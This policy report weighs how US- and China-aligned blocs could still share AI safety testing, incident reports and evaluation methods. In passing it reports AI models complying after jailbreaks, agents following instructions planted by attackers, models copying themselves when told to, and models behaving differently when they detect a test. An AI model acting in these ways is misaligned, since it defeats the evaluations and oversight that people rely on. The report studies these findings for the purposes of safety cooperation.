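China has no single government institute like Britain's. In February 2025, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other Chinese institutions presented themselves in Paris as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, under the name China AI Safety and Development Association. Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest studied the association for the Carnegie Endowment that year and thought that its main job was to represent China abroad and that its members did their testing separately.

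The Shanghai laboratory does similar work to the American and British institutes. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", but it could not rule out that most of them had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, has run the same set of tests on about 50 models from China, the United States and Europe.

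Chinese regulators test for a much narrower range of dangers than the Shanghai laboratory does, and a model could pass their tests while being very good at hacking. Under a standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, a company offering a chatbot to the public needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is threats to the political system. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

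### Where Chinese and Western testers meet

| Forum | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| International testing network | Outside | Founding member |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Researchers took part | Researchers and companies took part |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Backed it | Did not back it |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI standards | Voting member | Voting member |

The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, according to Singapore AISI's *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Participants included researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed on research priorities, including better ways to measure risk, and argued that rivals could share some safety work because it gives neither side much advantage.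 The consensus is a research agenda, so no government has to act on it.

Singapore, the host, is also a founder of Pax Silica. The draft letter would not stop it from inviting Chinese scientists to a conference, but if Washington read "duplicative initiatives" broadly, an official planning the next one might hesitate to invite them.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Time magazine reported that about 30 countries and international organisations, including China, supported the second edition in February 2026, and that the United States declined to. The US decision had nothing to do with membership of a rival body. The report gives both blocs a common account of the evidence, including the finding that some models behave differently when they detect a test, but it does not set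 out testing procedures.

The AI committee run jointly by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, comes closer to doing that. It held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018, and an American organisation provides its secretariat. China has adopted as a national standard the committee's rules on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Those rules concern record-keeping and responsibility more than dangerous abilities, and such committees take years to agree on a text. But the committee can give both sides a useful common vocabulary for testing without either joining the other's bloc.

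Washington and Beijing may also compare testing practices directly, in the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on.

### Why each side has to test the other's models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report criticizing American companies for adopting Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the news site The Record. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

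If the chairs are right about the risk, American testers need to examine these models closely. A ban on federal use would still leave the models running in thousands of private companies, in partner countries and on laptops. Testers don't need Beijing's permission to run open weights on their own machines, and they could keep doing so under an exclusivity rule as long as China kept releasing weights.

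In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (its most secure model) | 8% |
| Likelihood that an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker | 12 times higher, on average | Baseline |
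| Misleading Chinese government narratives repeated | Four times as many | Baseline |

CAISI later published a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company. The jailbreak gap in the DeepSeek study is too large for the choice of judge to explain. However, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, without any extra safeguards from the company's online service, while it could reach the closed American models only through their developers' services. The comparison is therefore fair for a business that downloads DeepSeek but less fair for someone who uses the company's website. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, so a government in WAICO might discount its findings.

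Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, to copy themselves and gave them the tools to try. Using the same set-up for both, the team reported a worse result for the Chinese model, which produced a working copy in 90% of attempts, compared with 50% for the American one. The team had told the models to copy themselves, so the test measured whether they could do it, not whether they would do it unprompted.

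Access is harder for researchers in mainland China who want to test American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their leading models there, so they may depend on whichever American models they can download or reach through intermediaries. They cannot examine the internals of the strongest American models, though most testers elsewhere can't either.

### Can anyone compare the results?

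Readers can usually compare models within one study, such as Fudan's, but rarely across studies from the two sides. CAISI reported how often attacks on a model succeeded, while the Shanghai laboratory sorted models into risk zones, and nobody can convert one measure into the other.

The results on politics are even harder to reconcile, because CAISI marks a model down for repeating the Chinese government's account of events, while the Chinese standard penalizes content that undermines the political system. The same answer about Taiwan could fail one test and pass the other. A technical committee can't settle that disagreement, but the two governments could still agree on tests for hacking or biological weapons, where they want to know roughly the same thing.

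A modest remedy would be for one institute on each side to test the same two open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, and publish full records of how it tested them. Any differences in the results would then come from the testers, and the records would help to show where they arose. The network's guidance already lists what to record. The draft letter does not forbid such an exercise, and neither side would have to reveal a closed model. No government has announced one yet.

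### Which results should stay among trusted states

Some test results are dangerous to publish, and so are some test questions. Publishing a finding that a particular downloadable model gives real help with a pathogen would warn health officials, but terrorists would also learn which model to use. The argument that members share more when secrets are safe is strongest for findings like this.

In February 2026 the network's members listed what testers should share as an open question, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued that testers should be as open as possible about purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as successful jailbreaks and questions on weapons or hacking, as UK AISI describes. Secrecy also keeps a test useful, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score too well.

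Canada's rule, like the Five Eyes' controls on who sees each document, depends on the information and not on which groups a government has joined. Canada has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration, yet few Americans would trust every signatory more than Canada with a hacking test. The network also shows that some members can work more closely together without expelling the others. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, without requiring the other members to give up anything. Kenya could keep writing fraud tasks while the institutes that hold weapons tests decline to share them with it.

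Strict secrecy within a bloc would also keep some findings from the people who most need them. If American testers discovered that a Chinese model helped with a pathogen, the Chinese developer would be in the best position to fix the next version. Testers would need a way to describe the problem to the developer without revealing the questions that exposed it.

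## Can states take sides on technology and still cooperate on safety?

The blocs could compromise along the lines of Canada's rule of being open about methods and secretive about dangerous details. Pax Silica could reserve chips, mineral deals and access to its strongest models for states that stay out of WAICO, but let every member send accident reports and test methods to anyone. Some people who want tight controls on technology already accept part of this. The main difficulty is that some safety information also helps competitors.

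In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two countries should keep safety cooperation separate from their disputes over technology. They want American and Chinese experts to exchange methods for assessing and reducing risks, but to keep chip export controls and access to American models off the agenda. Instead of trading concessions, each government would adopt safety measures because it thinks them worthwhile and tell the other what it learned, an approach they credit to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They point out that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, agrees that such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. They say little about other states, though they would keep any work on WAICO on a separate track.

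An episode in April 2026 shows how the separation can work. Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It set up a programme to help selected organisations protect their systems, which grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The public warning still reached Beijing, and MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point in the effort to restart talks on AI risk. But the warning was less useful than access to the model, and Chinese defenders presumably had to wait for software makers to publish fixes.

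### Which safety information rivals can share

In the most systematic study of the question, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify four risks of working with a rival. The work might make AI more dangerous everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might also expose national secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. And a hostile partner might use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

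Bucknall and colleagues then assessed these risks for four kinds of work. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols, such as standards for incident reports, and on ways to verify claims about AI systems. They thought cooperation on shared infrastructure and model testing would be harder, but did not advise against either. These are expert judgements, and the study covers only the risks of cooperation and does not weigh them against the benefits.

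The table below sorts five types of safety information by the same concerns. The sorting is original to this report, and some entries would depend on the model.

| Type | Rivals can usually share | Better to hold back | How it might help a rival compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident notices | What happened, when, and who may be affected | Steps that an attacker could repeat | Very little |
| Test methods | Scoring rules, settings, translations, harmless questions | Weapons and hacking questions, and techniques that draw out a model's full ability | Those techniques also improve products |
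| Test results | Whether a model crossed an agreed danger level | Detailed scores on weapons and hacking | Scores give a developer a target |
| Safeguards | General designs and how well they worked | A company's own security arrangements | Some safeguards make models more useful |
| Weaknesses | A private warning to whoever can fix the problem | Working attacks, until the repair is out | A rival could use them to attack or spy |

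Accident notices are the easiest to share because a competitor can't build a better model from one. They can still reveal things a company would prefer to hide. In its account of the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its internal agent lacked the safeguards of its public products. Governments could leave such details out of a notice, much as fisheries bodies withhold data that would expose a single captain's catch. Agreeing on what to report is harder. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an incident, which each country could use in its own reporting system.

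Experts disagree about sharing test methods. MacCarthy and Schonander put testing protocols and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, at the centre of the exchange. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can improve it. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products.

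The two positions differ less than they seem to. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states pursue a common aim separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Joint testing is collaboration and may require access to a partner's models and computers. Describing in general terms how one tests AI systems for hacking skills is coordination, and an expert can do it without revealing the best prompts. Officials may also disagree less about the subject matter than they expect. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues (2025) compared policy and company documents from both countries and found overlapping concerns, including the reliability of AI systems.

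AI testers need to limit how much detail they share about their results. The Open Skies Treaty offers a model. It let Russia and Western countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. AI testers could similarly agree to report only whether a model had crossed a danger level.

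Sharing safeguards carries a different risk, because some of them also improve the product. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a model less likely to give harmful replies and more pleasant to use. Sharing such a method helps a competitor. But a country may also gain when its rival's systems are safer. The United States acted on this reasoning in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Methods for checking whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent might also be simple enough to share without revealing secrets, and they judge such work less risky than testing the models themselves.

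Weaknesses are the hardest type of safety information to share. A government that finds a flaw in a rival's model might want to keep it secret for its spies to use, and no rule about blocs would remove that temptation. But the United States also has a reason to disclose flaws in Chinese open-weight models, because American companies run many of them and would benefit from the repair.

### What the arrangement would need

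The draft letter would first need a written exception for safety cooperation, because it bars "duplicative initiatives" and does not make clear whether a safety body could count as one. A single sentence might be enough, such as "Nothing in this commitment prevents a signatory from reporting AI incidents or comparing safety tests with any state." The exception should cover activities as well as named bodies, because WAICO combines safety with training and technology deals. WAICO's Council can admit non-members as observers, so a state that gave up full membership might still attend its meetings on safety.

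The bloc would also need a status for outsiders that follow its safety rules, like the one the fisheries bodies give to cooperating non-members. Pax Silica already has looser forms of participation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 12 affiliate countries took part in the June summit and that Taiwan endorsed the bloc's principles in a separate statement. A safety affiliate could promise to test models and report accidents, and in return receive warnings and expert help but no preferential access to chips.

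Mutual recognition of tests means one government accepts results from another's laboratories, so developers don't have to pay for the same test twice. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that common evaluation methods would help developers in poorer countries most, because duplicate certification costs them relatively more.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how to measure underground nuclear explosions, so each side hosted a test and let the other measure it with its own instruments. This Joint Verification Experiment helped both governments agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty that limited the size of tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as cooperation that advanced arms control during an intense rivalry.

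Recognition could also lower standards if a government accepted every foreign pass. Suppose that 100 models are truly dangerous, that bloc A's testers wrongly pass 10 of them, and that bloc B's wrongly pass 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, the numbers that reach users in A are:

| Rule in bloc A | Dangerous models that get through |
|---|---|
| Rely on A's tests alone | 10 |
| Accept a pass from either side | 37 |
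| Require a pass from both | 3 |

The figures are invented, and the last is too optimistic, because testers who use similar methods tend to miss the same things. But the example gives a government reason to take a rival's warnings seriously without accepting its assurances. The rival might fail a competitor's product on purpose, so the government shouldn't ban a model because of a warning alone, but it could run its own test again.

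Finally, governments would have to let testers reach the models they test, which conflicts with reserving access for friendly countries. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories now want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, so membership has not protected even members from this uncertainty. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions of secure test environments that keep the test data private. A similar setup for models could let an outside tester submit questions to a company's own computers and receive only the result.

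The same episode suggests that exclusive membership adds little to a state's ability to control who gets its technology. The United States controlled access to the models through export law, as it does with chips, and did not need to know which organisations a foreign customer's government had joined.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

States from both camps already meet in two UN bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

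The US government has opposed both the Dialogue and the panel. It spoke against the Dialogue in the Security Council the day before the launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations. Newsday reports that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach". Later that month the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

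American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. There is no public sign that the United States punished these allies, which is some evidence that members of a US-led bloc can take part in safety bodies that the US government dislikes.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot yet guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence, Tanner and colleagues report. This makes the panel less useful to a government that wants to know what to do, but it may also be why the panel can survive in a divided world. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations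 on AI, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies lose authority when they fail to balance credibility with political legitimacy.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and wider use of AI. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation, so the American rejection of global governance has not meant a complete boycott.

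The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs must lead governments towards "common understandings" in time for a UN review in September 2027. South Korea is a founding member of Pax Silica, so one of Washington's closest partners will help run a process that Washington opposed. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after May 2027, whereas the panel's members serve until February 2029.

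### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use the G20, whose members include both the United States and China, to promote cooperation on AI safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

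Incident reporting and independent checks are roughly what the middle position needs, and nothing in the published outline depends on which bloc a state belongs to. The G20 may also suit Washington better than the UN. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that on 2 September, under the American presidency, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies. However, that statement was about promoting innovation, and the United States has been an unreliable member. It boycotted the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other members adopted a declaration without it.

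Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham is presenting Britain as an honest broker. Chatham House supports the idea, pointing to Britain's strong research on AI safety, its dialogue with both Washington and Beijing, and its Commonwealth ties. Beijing may have doubts because Britain co-founded Pax Silica. Britain also has no dedicated AI law to offer as an example, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces such a law.

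The compact will probably not be binding, since the G20 works by consensus and has no permanent staff to check what members do. It could still include a promise that no government will penalise another for reporting an incident or joining a safety exercise. That promise would give third states the written exception they lack, and would require the two leading powers to give up very little. Kazakhstan and Singapore are not G20 members, so Britain would have to invite them or open the text for others to sign.

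### Objections to the separation

A critic could object that officials cannot separate safety data from security data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to it. No government would give a rival that knowledge. In such cases the safety data is also security data, and it is sensible not to share it. The objection is much weaker for a notice that an AI agent has entered a hospital's computers, or for a method of scoring AI answers in Telugu.

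Others worry that rivals would exploit openness. Governments and companies already use international standards for their own benefit. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and China could then require foreign companies to follow them. But they conclude that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well. In July 2026 a Chinese government institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources. The invitation could be a bid for influence, but foreign testers can check by examining what the institute contributes. For shared software, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people to find hidden flaws.

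Talks can also drift away from safety. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion turned to politics and trade. They recommend that the United States send both senior officials and technical experts, so that it can match whoever China sends.

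A leading power might punish members for contact with a rival even if the agreement allowed it. The UN vote is reassuring, but it may show only that Washington tolerates symbolic acts by allies it needs. Washington could treat a weaker state that shared test results with China differently, and Pax Silica has no independent body to hear an appeal. The best protection may be Washington's own AI incident channel with Beijing, since an American official would find it awkward to punish Kazakhstan for a similar conversation.

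Universal bodies may also settle for weak rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the difficulty of moving 193 countries beyond "the lowest common denominator". The preparations for the Geneva Dialogue suggest why, since governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most of the others who made submissions put safety first. The co-chairs' four areas of emerging agreement begin with AI's promise for development and the gaps between countries, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

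This objection holds for rules but is weaker for sharing information. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that willing countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests. Chatham House thinks such technical steps are possible even as tensions rise, though it expects them to help countries outside the rivalry most. It also says that the UN cannot bind the United States or China. A universal body that gave everyone the same definition of an incident would still be useful even if it never regulated developers, and smaller groups could add stricter rules.

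### Do supply chains need a choice of camp?

In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that Washington should tie it to a choice between the United States and China. He argues that many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and that Trump's policies "might not have staying power". He also questions whether AI is a zero-sum technology, since governments will need more global coordination to manage its risks.

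Supporters of Pax Silica can reasonably reply that a government can join the UN panel, sign the Manchester Compact and report every accident while buying its chips and selling its minerals within one bloc. On this view, exclusive supply chains do not weaken safety coordination, provided that someone writes an exception for it. Bean adds that without partners on the American side, many countries could fall behind or choose less secure AI. He also values Pax Silica's flexibility, which lets Washington make a separate deal with each partner based on what that partner does best.

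That flexibility counts against a blanket ban. Bean notes that the second phase of the American cargo-verification project could extend beyond Pax Silica's members to countries such as Indonesia. Officials planned this before Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July, and they may drop it. If they keep it, the United States will be helping a WAICO signatory track sensitive shipments because the tracking is useful.

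Bremmer's doubt about staying power is harder to answer, because a mine or a chip factory has to outlast the president who encouraged it. Supporters can reply, as Bean does, that concern about technology is bipartisan in Washington, but Bean also concedes that the bloc had produced few tangible results by the summer of 2026. The long-term purchase guarantees he has suggested would give both sides more certainty than a promise to stay out of WAICO.
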